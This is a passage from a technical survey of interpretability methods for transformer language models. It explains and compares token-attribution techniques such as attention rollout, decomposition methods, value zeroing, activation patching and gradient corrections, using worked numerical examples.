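The paper gives two reasons for avoiding ordinary lengths. The layer outputs in these models point in roughly similar directions, but the individual terms are more spread out, so their direction matters. A few entries of the vectors are also very large, and squaring lets them dominate the length. Adding absolute values instead of squares reduces their influence.

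The paper compared its distance-based score with one based on lengths, keeping everything else the same, including the use of squared entries. The test deletes the highest-scoring tokens from a sentence and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. For BERT classifying the sentiment of short film reviews, the average fall was 0.30 with distances and 0.134 with lengths. Distances also beat lengths in the paper's other comparisons, and switching from squares to absolute values usually brought a smaller improvement. Because the test measures changes in predictions, it only indirectly supports ALTI as a description of a layer's output.

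ALTI needs only a forward pass and the model's weights. Some later papers call it a gradient-based method, but it computes no gradients, and the gradient methods in its paper are baselines.

### Chaining layers with attention rollout

Each term so far belongs to a position, but above the first layer, the vector at a position already mixes several tokens. Tracing the output back to the input therefore requires combining the per-layer scores. The usual method is attention rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced for attention weights.

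Let A be a layer's matrix of attention weights, averaged over its heads, with one row for each position that reads and one column for each position it reads from. If the value and output matrices are ignored, attention turns the matrix of vectors V into AV, and the residual connection makes this V + AV = (A + I)V. Dividing by two makes each row sum to 1 again, which gives the matrix used for one layer:

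Â = 0.5A + 0.5I.

Rollout multiplies these matrices from the first layer to the layer of interest, Âₗ · … · Â₂ · Â₁. Each entry of the product sums the strengths of all paths from one input token to one position, where a path's strength is the product of the weights along it. Methods that chain other per-layer scores, including ALTI, replace Â with their own matrices.

In the two-token example, one step of rollout gives the earlier token 0.5 × 0.881 = 0.440 and the current token 0.5 × 0.119 + 0.5 = 0.560. Their actual shares of the output are 70% and 30%, so rollout reverses their order. It weights the residual and the attention output equally, although attention supplies 2.762 of 3.762, or 73%, in this example. Rollout also ignores the values, so at the same attention weight, a token with an embedding of 3 counts no more than one with an embedding of 1. In BERT, equal weighting errs in the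 opposite direction, implying a context-mixing ratio of almost 50% when the measured ratio was 18.8%.

The error grows with depth. If a second layer had the same attention weights, the earlier token's share would be 68.7% and the current token's would be 31.3%. After twelve such layers, the current token's share would be 0.1%. If 18.8% of each layer's output came from the earlier token instead, the current token's share after twelve layers would be 8%.

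This example also shows a bias that affects every model with a causal mask. The first position can read only from itself, so its vector is attributed entirely to the first token, and every later position reads from it again in each layer. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will favour the first tokens in such models and recommend correcting for the number of positions each position can read. They ran their experiments without a causal mask.

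Their main test used a six-layer model trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the change in the model's prediction. In the last layer, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. They also tried attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the most that could flow from a token to a position. Its correlation was 0.70. The improvement was much smaller in a larger model, a version of BERT trained on sentiment. There they compared the scores with gradients instead, and found correlations of 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

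Rollout with equal weights is still in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a transformer that classifies images. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) studies the mathematics of rollout matrices, but states that terms such as "influence" refer only to what the rollout matrix encodes, not to how the model's hidden vectors develop. This limit is sensible for a method that uses only attention weights, especially since different weights can sometimes produce the same output.

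### Measured residuals and the second normalisation

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) keeps rollout's multiplication but replaces the attention weights with the lengths of terms, and the assumed residual with the actual one. It also includes the second layer normalisation in each BERT layer, which comes after the MLP, but leaves out the MLP's own output because its activation function prevents an exact split. The MLP still has a small effect on the scores because its output is part of the vector whose standard deviation the second normalisation uses.

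They tested each addition by comparing the chained scores with gradient times input for BERT's predictions. On the short film reviews, the average rank correlations were:

| Per-layer scores used in rollout | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention weights, equal residual | −0.24 |
| Lengths of terms, equal residual | 0.48 |
| Lengths of terms, measured residual | 0.73 |
| The same, with the first layer normalisation | −0.21 |
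| The same, with both layer normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 |

Using the measured residual clearly helps. The collapse after adding only the first normalisation is surprising, because that version describes the attention block more completely. ALTI also includes only the first normalisation, yet it does well in its own tests, where adding the second made almost no difference. A plausible explanation is that the first normalisation's learned scale enlarges a few entries, which distorts lengths much more than it distorts the sums of absolute values that ALTI uses. The second normalisation would then scale those entries back down.

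The benchmark in this test is another attribution method, so a high correlation shows agreement with gradients, not accuracy. In the ALTI paper's deletion tests, GlobEnc did better than plain rollout and worse than ALTI in every comparison. Decomposition is much faster than computing gradients. For 256 sentences, Modarressi and colleagues needed about two hours to compute layer-by-layer gradients between all pairs of positions, and about five seconds to compute all their decomposition-based scores together.

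### Carrying vectors through the MLP

Rollout loses each term's direction because it reduces the term to a single number before passing it to the next layer. Suppose the vector at some position is (1, 1), of which token A supplied (1, 0) and token B supplied (0, 1). If a head in the next layer reads only the first entry, it gets A's part and none of B's. Rollout records only that the two tokens had equal shares, so it divides what the head reads equally between them.

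DecompX avoids this by keeping the vectors. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, write the vector at position i as a sum of parts xᵢ←ₖ, one for each input token k. Before the first layer, the vector at each position belongs entirely to its own token. Attention then updates the parts by

zᵢ←ₖ = Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ xⱼ←ₖ Wʰ,

where h runs over the heads, j over the positions and Wʰ combines the head's value and output matrices. Token k's part at position i is therefore collected from token k's parts at every position the head reads. The residual connection adds the old part, and the normalisation works as before. For a text of n tokens, each layer now needs up to n² vectors instead of n.

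The remaining obstacle is the MLP's activation function f. Its input u is the sum of the tokens' parts, but applying f to each part and adding the results does not give f(u). DecompX replaces f with the straight line through the origin that meets it at u. It multiplies each part by the line's slope, f(u)/u, so the results add up to f(u).

*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, by Oh and Schuler (2023), uses the tangent at u instead. Its slope is the derivative f′(u), and the tangent usually misses the origin, which leaves a constant that belongs to no token. Take the activation function f(u) = u/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), known as Swish, and an input of 1 to which token A contributes 3 and token B contributes −2:

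| | Token A | Token B | No token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the function | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Line through the origin | 2.193 | −1.462 | 0 | 0.731 |
| Tangent | 2.783 | −1.855 | −0.197 | 0.731 |

Both splits add up exactly to the output, but they give the tokens different amounts. The difference can be much larger. Near u = −1.28, where this function has its minimum, the tangent is flat, so it assigns the whole output to the constant and nothing to any token, while the line through the origin passes on 22% of each part.

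The methods also differ in how they treat the bias vectors that many models add in each layer. DecompX divides each bias among the tokens, giving larger shares to tokens whose parts of the output are long and point in nearly the same or the opposite direction as the bias. Oh and Schuler collect all biases and constants in a separate term that they carry through the network. This is more transparent, since no token receives credit for something the model would add anyway, but the separate term can grow large in a deep model, leaving less of the output attributed to tokens.

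Modarressi and colleagues report that, on several datasets, DecompX outperformed earlier decomposition and gradient methods at finding the tokens that mattered to a classifier. Oh and Schuler studied a left-to-right model, a version of OPT with about 125 million parameters. They subtracted one token's contribution from the scores for the next word, recomputed the probabilities and recorded the change in the log-probability of the actual next word. This measure correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient norms. They attribute the weak correlation with gradient norms partly to the softmax saturation described earlier.

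The derivation covers an MLP that applies a function to each entry separately. Many newer models use gated MLPs, which multiply two vectors computed from the same input. A product of two sums does not split into one term per token, so a decomposition needs another rule for gated MLPs.

### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, supplies such a rule and obtains the whole decomposition through ordinary gradient software. The software normally differentiates every operation in the network. Golden instructs it to treat chosen factors as constants: the attention weights, the number by which RMSNorm divides each vector, and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. This leaves the model's output unchanged, but the derivatives are now those of a linear function. Golden calls the result the detached Jacobian. It has one matrix Jᵢ⁺ per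 input token, and the output is

h = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺ xᵢ.

In the two-token example, the detached derivatives are 0.881 and 1.119, so the total is 0.881 × 3 + 1.119 × 1 = 3.762. Gradient times input, which lets the attention weights vary, gave 4.602. Freezing the normalisation factor also removes the problem that made gradient times input vanish in the first sublayer, because shrinking an embedding now shrinks the normalised vector too.

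Golden tested the reconstruction on models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families with the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The standard deviation of the error was about a millionth of the output's standard deviation in 32-bit arithmetic, and about a thousandth in 16-bit arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output. The near-exact result depends on these models having no bias vectors, since a constant bias term would not be proportional to any embedding. It also holds only for the input at which the matrices were computed.

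The method works for the output of any layer and for what the attention or MLP sublayer adds. Golden used it to examine which directions each matrix transmits, and found that a few accounted for most of each matrix. When he translated the strongest output directions into vocabulary items, words such as "bridge" and "Golden" appeared in the middle and later layers, but the results from early layers were unintelligible. The translation therefore reveals little about how early layers combine tokens, although the sizes of the parts can still be measured there.

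An accurate reconstruction confirms that the calculation is correct, but not that it attributes the output to the right tokens, because other matrices would reproduce the output just as well. In the two-token example, multiplying the earlier embedding by 1.254 and the current one by 0 also gives 3.762, but attributes the whole output to the earlier token. The detached Jacobian is more principled because it follows the model's own operations, but it still depends on which factors are frozen.

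This choice can matter a great deal in gated MLPs. Each entry of the hidden vector is a product g·z, where g has passed through the activation function and z has not. Golden freezes g and lets the derivative pass through z. If one token determines g and another determines z, the second token gets credit for the entire product, even though the first may have determined whether the gate was open. Freezing z instead would credit the first token, and the sum over tokens would be the same.

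### What fixed attention weights leave out

The same issue arises in attention, where every method in this section holds the attention weights fixed. The methods credit each token with what its value vector contributes to the output, but not with its effect on the weights.

In the two-token example, the current token's part is 1.119, and the current token also supplies the query. If its embedding were zero, the query would be zero too, and the head would divide its attention equally between the two tokens. The earlier token's term would drop from 2.642 to 1.5 and the current token's term would be zero, so y would be 1.5. A decomposition with fixed weights would instead predict 2.642, because it subtracts only the current token's part. About half of the current token's effect comes from directing attention to the earlier token, and the decomposition assigns that half to the earlier token.

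The earlier token's part instead overstates its effect. The part is 2.642, but setting the token's embedding to zero lowers y by only 2.031, because attention shifts to the current token.

BERT's separator token may be a real example of this. Its vectors are short, so its contribution is small, which correctly describes what it adds to the stream. But the attention it receives would otherwise go to other tokens, whose vectors are often longer. If heads use the separator to avoid collecting unwanted information, its main effect is to keep other tokens' contributions small. A decomposition with fixed weights records those small contributions but doesn't attribute them to the separator.

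## Changing a token and measuring how the layer responds

The most direct test of whether a layer output depends on a token is to change the token and run the model again. This needs no linear approximation, because the attention weights, normalisation factors and MLP outputs are all recomputed for the new input. In the two-token example, zeroing the earlier token lowers y by 2.031, and zeroing the current token lowers it by 2.262. Gradient times input predicted 3.272 and 1.329, and the decomposition with fixed attention weights gave 2.642 and 1.119.

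The researcher has to decide what to replace the token with and whether to make the change at the input or inside the network. Both decisions affect what the resulting number means.

### Swapping words

Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, ran GPT-2 on sequences of 600 words, then ran it again with a single word swapped for a plausible alternative. They recorded the change in each unit, meaning one entry of a layer's output vector, at every position from the swapped word onwards. Averaging these changes by distance gives the unit's integration window:

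θ[Δ] = (1/IK) Σᵢ Σₖ |aᵢ[k + Δ] − aᵢᵏ[k + Δ]|.

Here aᵢ[j] is the unit's value at position j of sequence i, and aᵢᵏ[j] is its value after swapping word k. Δ is the distance from the swapped word, I is the number of sequences, and K is the number of swaps per sequence. Because units differ in scale, Skrill and Norman-Haignere divide the window by its value at distance 0, which was always the largest.

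Suppose we change the earlier token in the two-token example from 3 to 2. The output at the current position falls from 3.762 to 2.731, a change of 1.031 at distance 1. At the earlier position, the head can read only from that position, so the output is twice the embedding and falls from 6 to 4, a change of 2 at distance 0. The normalised window at distance 1 is 1.031/2, or 0.52. Leaving out the residual term would halve the change at distance 0 and double the normalised window, so this measure also depends on whether the layer output includes that term.

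The window measures how much changing one word, while keeping all the others fixed, affects the layer at a given distance, averaged over many texts. To study a particular structure, such as a sentence boundary, Skrill and Norman-Haignere kept the results for each pair of positions separate instead of averaging by distance.

They drew each replacement from the five words that a second language model considered most probable in that position, excluding the original. This keeps the text natural, but the original and its replacement often have much in common. If "walked" replaces "ran", a layer that responds only to the past tense shows no change. The size of the change to the input can also vary, since some positions allow replacements that differ more from the original. For the analysis of sentence boundaries, they therefore matched the average distance between the old and new embeddings across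 positions, though this meant allowing improbable words.

Replacing a word can also change the number of tokens. If a two-token word replaces a one-token word, every later token moves by one position, so a position-by-position comparison compares different words. Skrill and Norman-Haignere used only single-token words in the boundary analysis because words at the ends of sentences tended to have slightly more tokens. They also removed punctuation and capital letters, which would have revealed the boundaries, but this made the input less like ordinary text.

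Experiments that reorder words also need to realign the outputs. In *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) shuffled sentences in chunks of one to seven words, then put the output vectors back in the original order to compare each word with itself. They also standardised every entry, so a distance near √2 on their scale means the new vectors are about as different from the originals as random vectors would be. Realignment can't remove every effect of moving a word, because BERT adds a different learned vector at each position, which changes the moved word's input.

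The method needs one forward pass for the original text and one for each swap. Swapping every word of a 600-word sequence once takes 601 passes, which cover all layers and units. Each swap shows how one word affects all later positions, whereas a backward pass shows how sensitive one chosen output is to every token. Swapping also needs no gradients, and it measures dependence through table lookups such as Engram's.

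### Cutting off the earlier text

Context truncation keeps only the last few tokens up to the position under study and discards everything before them. Researchers at Google DeepMind used it to test whether early layers mainly process nearby tokens. They ran a model on long passages, ran it again on the last few tokens of each, and compared the residual streams at the final position. With h for the vector from the full text, h̃ for the one from the truncated text, and μ for the mean vector over all tokens, their measure is

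s = (h − μ)·(h̃ − μ) / (‖h − μ‖ ‖h̃ − μ‖).

This is the cosine similarity after subtracting the mean. The subtraction matters because residual streams often share a large component regardless of the text. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If their mean is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1. The DeepMind researchers suggest interpreting the result by squaring it, so a similarity of 0.9 means that the two vectors share about 81% of their variation.

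The similarity could also be high because the current token dominates the stream and each layer changes it only slightly. To check, they cut some passages down to the current token, preceded by a beginning-of-text marker. The similarity was much lower than with five tokens, even after the first layer, so the other nearby tokens must have affected the stream.

Truncation keeps only the recent tokens and measures how well they determine the layer output. It can't show which of the discarded tokens mattered. Besides removing information, it shifts the attention that went to the discarded tokens onto those that remain. In the two-token example, deleting the earlier token lowers y by 1.762. Setting its embedding to zero lowers y more, by 2.031, because the zeroed token still takes some of the attention.

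Truncation also moves the remaining tokens to the beginning of the text. In models with a learned vector for each position, such as GPT-2, this changes the tokens' input vectors unless the researcher keeps the original position numbers. The DeepMind researchers found unusually low similarities at full stops and line breaks. They guess that models sometimes use an early full stop or line break as an attention sink, a token that receives otherwise unused attention, and give it a very long vector. Truncation can turn an ordinary full stop into an attention sink, which changes the layer output even if the discarded text was irrelevant.

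Every position needs its own truncated run, but the runs are short. If each run contains five tokens and a beginning marker, the model processes 3,600 tokens for 600 positions, as many as in six passes over a 600-token text.

### Zeroing a value inside one layer

Changing a token at the input also changes its query and key, and so the attention weights. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), Mohebbi and colleagues argue that this makes input changes a poor basis for measuring how a layer mixes its inputs, since the altered run has a different attention pattern from the original. Their alternative, value zeroing, sets the value vector at position j to zero in every head of one layer. The queries, keys, attention weights and residual stream entering the layer stay as they were. The rest of the layer then runs as usual, including the MLP, and the score is the cosine distance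 between the new and the original output at position i:

Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(x̃ᵢ, x̃ᵢ⁻ʲ),

where x̃ᵢ is the original output and x̃ᵢ⁻ʲ is the output without position j's value. Mohebbi and colleagues also tried Euclidean distance and rank correlation, and found the same pattern.

For a single number such as y, cosine distance is uninformative, so the table uses the plain change.

| Change to the two-token example | New y | Fall in y |
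|---|---|---|
| Earlier token's embedding set to zero | 1.731 | 2.031 |
| Earlier token deleted | 2.000 | 1.762 |
| Earlier token's value set to zero | 1.119 | 2.642 |
| Current token's embedding set to zero | 1.500 | 2.262 |
| Current token's value set to zero | 3.642 | 0.119 |

The earlier token's value-zeroing score, 2.642, equals its part in the decomposition because both methods hold the attention weights fixed. The current token's score is only 0.119 because value zeroing leaves its residual term and query in place.

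Mohebbi and colleagues deliberately left the residual intact in value zeroing. They object that the context-mixing ratio of Kobayashi and colleagues treats the whole residual as the current position's own contribution, although above the first layer it already contains information from other tokens. Value zeroing avoids this problem by measuring only what a position passes on through attention in the current layer. But above the first layer, its scores also describe positions rather than tokens, so tracing them back to the input still requires rollout.

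Unlike the decompositions, value zeroing needs no rule for dividing up the MLP, but its scores don't generally add up to the output. For a text of n tokens, it recomputes each layer n times, which across all layers takes about as much computation as n forward passes.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on sentences in which one word determines the correct form of a masked word, such as "pictures" in "The pictures of Martha [...] not disgust Anne", where the missing verb is "do", not "does". In BERT, value zeroing assigned more weight to these words than the other context-mixing methods did. After rollout, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the effect of blanking out each word on the prediction, or 0.31 in a version of BERT trained further on the task. These correlations were the highest in the comparison, but still low. Strong agreement would be surprising, because blanking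 out a word changes the attention weights, which value zeroing leaves fixed.

They also concluded that gradient methods are unsuitable for studying individual layers. But they tested gradients of the prediction with respect to the layer's vectors, so their result provides little evidence about gradients of a layer's output with respect to the input tokens.

### Patching in a vector from another prompt

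Activation patching replaces an internal vector with one that the model computed for a different prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the internal vectors.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
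3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but insert one of the stored vectors in its original place.

If the model answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the inserted vector carried enough information to change the answer. Most studies measure the effect on the prediction, but we can equally record a higher layer's output. With h₁, h₂ and h₃ for that output in the three runs, the fraction of the difference that the patch restores is

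R = (h₃ − h₂)·(h₁ − h₂) / ‖h₁ − h₂‖².

R is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean output. It is similar to the share of the gap that Busigin and Pinter closed in their experiments with split words.

Only the patched vector and what the model computes from it can differ from the corrupted run. Researchers can therefore use patching to find the positions and layers through which a difference between two prompts reaches the output. If the patched vector is a token's embedding, patching is the same as swapping the token.

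Path patching is a narrower form that passes the inserted vector to only one of the components that use it. Suppose the second prompt in the two-token example has an earlier token of 2 instead of 3. Inserting only the new value lowers y by 0.881, while inserting only the new key lowers it by 0.299. Swapping the whole token lowers y by 1.031, which is less than the sum of the two effects, because losing attention to the token lowers y by less when the token's value is smaller.

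A patched vector can carry information from more than one token. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If random words replace both tokens, restoring the neuron's original value is enough to restore the answer, because the model computed that value from both original words. Restoring only the head's output does not restore the answer, because "Peace" is still missing.

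The two prompts must also line up token by token, or the stored vectors will be inserted at the wrong positions. Each patch requires another run after the first two, so testing every position of a 20-token prompt in 12 layers takes 240 patched runs.

### What to put in a token's place

Replacing a vector with zeros is simple, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning inside a network. They consider replacing it with the average vector over a dataset slightly more principled. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the argument that the model would never produce either vector itself, so its response may not reflect how it normally works. A vector from another prompt is usually closer to what the model normally processes.

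Taking the replacement from a real prompt also lets the researcher choose what to vary. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" traces information about the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation traces information about the language. In the first case, patching a vector that encodes only that the sentence is about a landmark would have no effect, even if the model needs that information to answer, because both prompts are about landmarks.

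Zhang and Nanda compared replacing tokens with similar ones to adding large random noise to the embeddings, a common alternative. They tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as with similar tokens. In another task, on a smaller GPT-2, a head known to help the model appeared to harm it when they used noise. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal operation and recommend replacing tokens with similar ones, though they don't dismiss the noise results altogether. In some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave the sharper peaks.

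Combining parts of natural vectors can produce an unnatural one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which all natural vectors lie within a circle of radius r. The vectors (r, 0) and (0, r) are on its edge, but taking the first entry from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which has length 1.41r and is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that several common interventions produce vectors outside the model's usual range. These vectors are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but they can mislead researchers if they activate parts of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. The result may then appear to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

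*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows how to check for this. In Gemma 3, the altered vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Natural variation between prompts was similar. Patching one position restored 24.3% of the effect under study, while patching the next position restored none, although the altered vectors there were just as close to the originals. A general disruption of the model would probably have affected the results of both patches.

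### Tokens that can substitute for each other

Changing one token at a time can miss a layer's dependence on information that occurs twice. Suppose the two-token example has a second earlier token, also with an embedding of 3. The head now gives each copy an attention weight of 0.468, and y is 3.873. The two copies together supply most of this output, but deleting one lowers y by only 0.111 because most of its attention shifts to the other. Deleting both lowers y by 1.873.

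We can see the dependence by starting with neither copy and adding one back, which raises y from 2 to 3.762. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. If either of two tokens is enough, as in an OR gate, removing one changes little, but restoring one when both are missing changes a lot. If the model needs both, as with "Nobel Peace", removing either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes combining the two procedures.

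Value zeroing, by contrast, gives each copy of the repeated token a score of 1.405, because the attention weights are fixed and the other copy's weight can't increase to compensate. These scores measure what each copy contributed in the original run, but they don't show that one copy would have been enough.

Single changes can also overstate the joint effect. In the original example, the separate effects of setting the two embeddings to zero add up to about 4.29, but setting both to zero lowers y by only 3.762. Part of y depends on both the earlier token's value and the current token's query, so each single change removes that part, and adding the two effects counts it twice.

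Testing tokens in pairs reveals some of these interactions, but a 60-token text has 1,770 pairs, and testing pairs can miss information that occurs more than twice. Changing whole phrases or sentences at once takes fewer tests. Truncation removes everything outside its window at once, but it still misses the layer's dependence on a distant token if the recent tokens contain the same information.

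Redundancy can also arise inside the network. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which contribute little until a researcher disables another head and then replace part of its effect. They cite a study in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the measured effect was about 30% of what the disabled head had contributed.

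## What softmax attention does to the measurements

The methods described so far treat attention weights differently. Decompositions hold them fixed, gradients account for small changes in them, and deleting a token makes the softmax recompute them. For a single head, we can calculate exactly how much these differences affect the measurements.

### The value route and the score route

Take one head at one reading position. Write sᵢ for the score of token i before the softmax, aᵢ for its attention weight, vᵢ for its value, and o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ for the head's output. Differentiating the softmax gives

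∂aⱼ/∂sⱼ = aⱼ(1 − aⱼ), and ∂aᵢ/∂sⱼ = −aᵢaⱼ for every other token i.

Raising one score therefore raises that token's weight and lowers all the others, in proportion to the weight they already have. Multiplying these changes by the values and adding them up gives

∂o/∂sⱼ = aⱼ(vⱼ − o).

Raising a token's attention score moves the output towards that token's value. The effect is small if the token has little weight or if the output is already close to that value.

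In a first layer without normalisation, the Jacobian block of an earlier token is then

∂o/∂xⱼ = aⱼW + aⱼ(vⱼ − o)(∂sⱼ/∂xⱼ),

where W is the value matrix. The term aⱼW is the value route, the effect of changing what the head collects from the token. The other term is the score route, the effect of changing how much the head attends to it. Decompositions with fixed attention weights keep only the value route.

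In the two-token example, these are the two terms of the earlier token's gradient, 0.881 and 0.210. The current token's value route contributes 0.119. The current token also affects the scores through both its key and its query. The key contributes −0.210 and the query 0.420, so the key cancels half of the query's effect.

### Saturation

With two tokens, the effect of a score on the output simplifies to a₁a₂(v₁ − v₂). The product a₁a₂ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

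| Score gap | Larger weight | a₁a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

At a gap of 10, the softmax is saturated and the scores contribute almost nothing to the gradient, although the output still depends on them. If the head in the example multiplied its scores by 5, they would be 15 and 5. Setting the earlier token's key to zero, while keeping its value the same, would then reduce its score to 0 and move nearly all the attention to the current token. The head's output would drop by 1.99, but the gradient predicts a drop of 0.0014. With the original scores, the same change lowers the output by 1.22, and the gradient predicts 0.63.

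Saturation also hides the head's dependence on tokens that get little attention. The current token's attention weight is now 0.000045, so small changes to its value or key barely affect the head's output, but raising its score by 10 would give it half the attention.

For deletion, there is an exact correction. If o′ is what the head would output without token j, then o = aⱼvⱼ + (1 − aⱼ)o′, which rearranges to

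o − o′ = aⱼ(vⱼ − o) / (1 − aⱼ).

The numerator is the score gradient. In the original example, dividing 0.210 by 0.119 gives 1.762, the fall in y when we delete the earlier token. In the saturated version, deleting the token changes y by about 22,000 times the score gradient. The formula holds for one head whose other inputs stay the same, so it doesn't extend to a stack of layers.

Integrated gradients can recover some of the lost effect, because its path may pass through inputs at which the softmax is not saturated. Halfway along the path from zero, the saturated example has a score gap of 2.5 and a₁a₂ is 0.070. In a model that normalises before attention, a path from a replacement word is more likely to pass through such inputs than a path from zero.

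### Redistribution and GIM

Redistribution of attention can hide a token's importance, as in the earlier example of deleting one of two identical tokens. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that this redistribution, which they call attention self-repair, also affects gradients.

Let z be the score of the predicted token and gᵢ the derivative of z with respect to attention weight aᵢ. The softmax derivative gives

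∂z/∂sⱼ = aⱼ Σₖ aₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

If all the tokens with substantial weight have the same g, the differences between them are zero, and only tokens with negligible weight contribute to the sum. Their terms are small because aₖ is small, so the gradient with respect to the score can be close to zero even if the gradient with respect to the weight is large.

Adding a second copy of the earlier token to the two-token example reduces the score gradient for each copy from 0.210 to 0.059. This is the same saturation as before, except that a group of tokens now dominates the softmax. The two copies together receive 94% of the attention, so raising one copy's score mostly takes weight from the other.

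Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in real models, among the 1% of attention weights with the most influence on the prediction. They found some in every input, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds they chose for illustration. In the cases they identified, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

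Their correction, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), runs the model normally but changes three steps of the backward pass:

- It computes the softmax derivative from scores divided by 2, which makes the attention weights more even.
- It treats the normalisation factor as a constant, as Golden's detached Jacobian does.
- Where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, it halves the gradient.

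Dividing the scores by 2 turns a gap of 10 into a gap of 5 and raises a₁a₂ from 0.000045 to 0.0066. It also changes cases that are not saturated, such as a gap of 2, which becomes 1 and raises a₁a₂ from 0.105 to 0.197.

Halving the gradient corrects a double count. In an example from Edin and colleagues, a model multiplies an input of 3 by 4 to get a query and by 5 to get a key. The product of query and key is 12 × 15 = 180, but gradient times input gives 360, because it counts the full effect once through the query and once through the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct 180 here, but it gives the wrong answer for an input that affects only the key, like the earlier token in the two-token example. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too coarse when an input contributes unequally to the two factors.

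GIM had an average score of 2.13 on a benchmark for finding the components responsible for a model's behaviour on a task, against 1.56 for the best integrated-gradients method and 0.27 for random selection. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores the sign of the attributions, it did about as well as integrated gradients. GIM was also used to rank input tokens in seven language models on six datasets, and it had the best results for most combinations of model and dataset.

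Most of that success with tokens doesn't come from the softmax correction. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn for five of the models, and the table below gives averages over those models and all six datasets. The "removal" column measures how much the prediction worsens without the top-ranked tokens (higher is better), and the "keeping" column measures how much it worsens with only those tokens (lower is better).

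| Version | Removal | Keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax correction | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the constant normalisation factor | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without the halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

It is also debatable whether a gradient should measure a joint effect at all. Edin and colleagues say this depends on which change is being considered, and that they assumed all the interacting scores would change together. When only one of two copies changes, the other compensates, so a measurement that ignores this overstates the layer's response. GIM is suited to measuring whether the layer uses the information the copies share.

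### Attention sinks

Because softmax weights have to sum to 1, a head can't give every token zero weight. The excess weight often goes to an attention sink, such as BERT's separator token, whose short value vector adds almost nothing to the output.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a sink with value 0 and a weight of 0.1 to another token with value 2. The output is 0.2. The sink's contribution is zero, but deleting it would raise the output to 2, because the other token's weight would become 1. The gradient of the output with respect to the sink's score is 0.9 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.18, so more attention to the sink would lower the output. If the sink's weight were 0.99 and the other token's were 0.01, the gradient would shrink to about −0.02, but deleting the sink would raise the output by 1.98.

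The value route, by contrast, equals aⱼW, so it depends on the sink's attention weight and not on its value. A Jacobian norm can therefore rank a sink highly even when the sink contributes nothing, because a slight change to its value would reach the output at 90% strength. Normalisation shrinks the gradients of long vectors, so it may offset this in models whose sinks have very long vectors. Whether a sink counts as important therefore depends on the measurement, not on its attention weight alone.

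### Different weights, same output

Sinks are a special case of a more general problem, which is that different attention patterns can produce exactly the same head output. Brunner and colleagues prove that infinitely many patterns do so when the text is long enough.

Let the text have n tokens, and let T be the matrix whose row i is the value of token i after the head's output matrix has mapped it to the width of the stream. A row a of attention weights then produces the output aT. If value vectors have dᵥ entries, T has rank at most dᵥ, however many rows it has. The proof looks for a change ã in the attention weights that leaves the output alone:

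1. Add a column of ones to T. The rank is now at most dᵥ + 1.
2. If n is greater than dᵥ + 1, there is a nonzero row vector ã whose product with this larger matrix is zero. This means that ãT = 0 and that the entries of ã sum to zero.
3. Softmax weights are always positive, so a + λã has only positive entries if λ is small enough. Its entries still sum to 1, and it gives the output (a + λã)T = aT.

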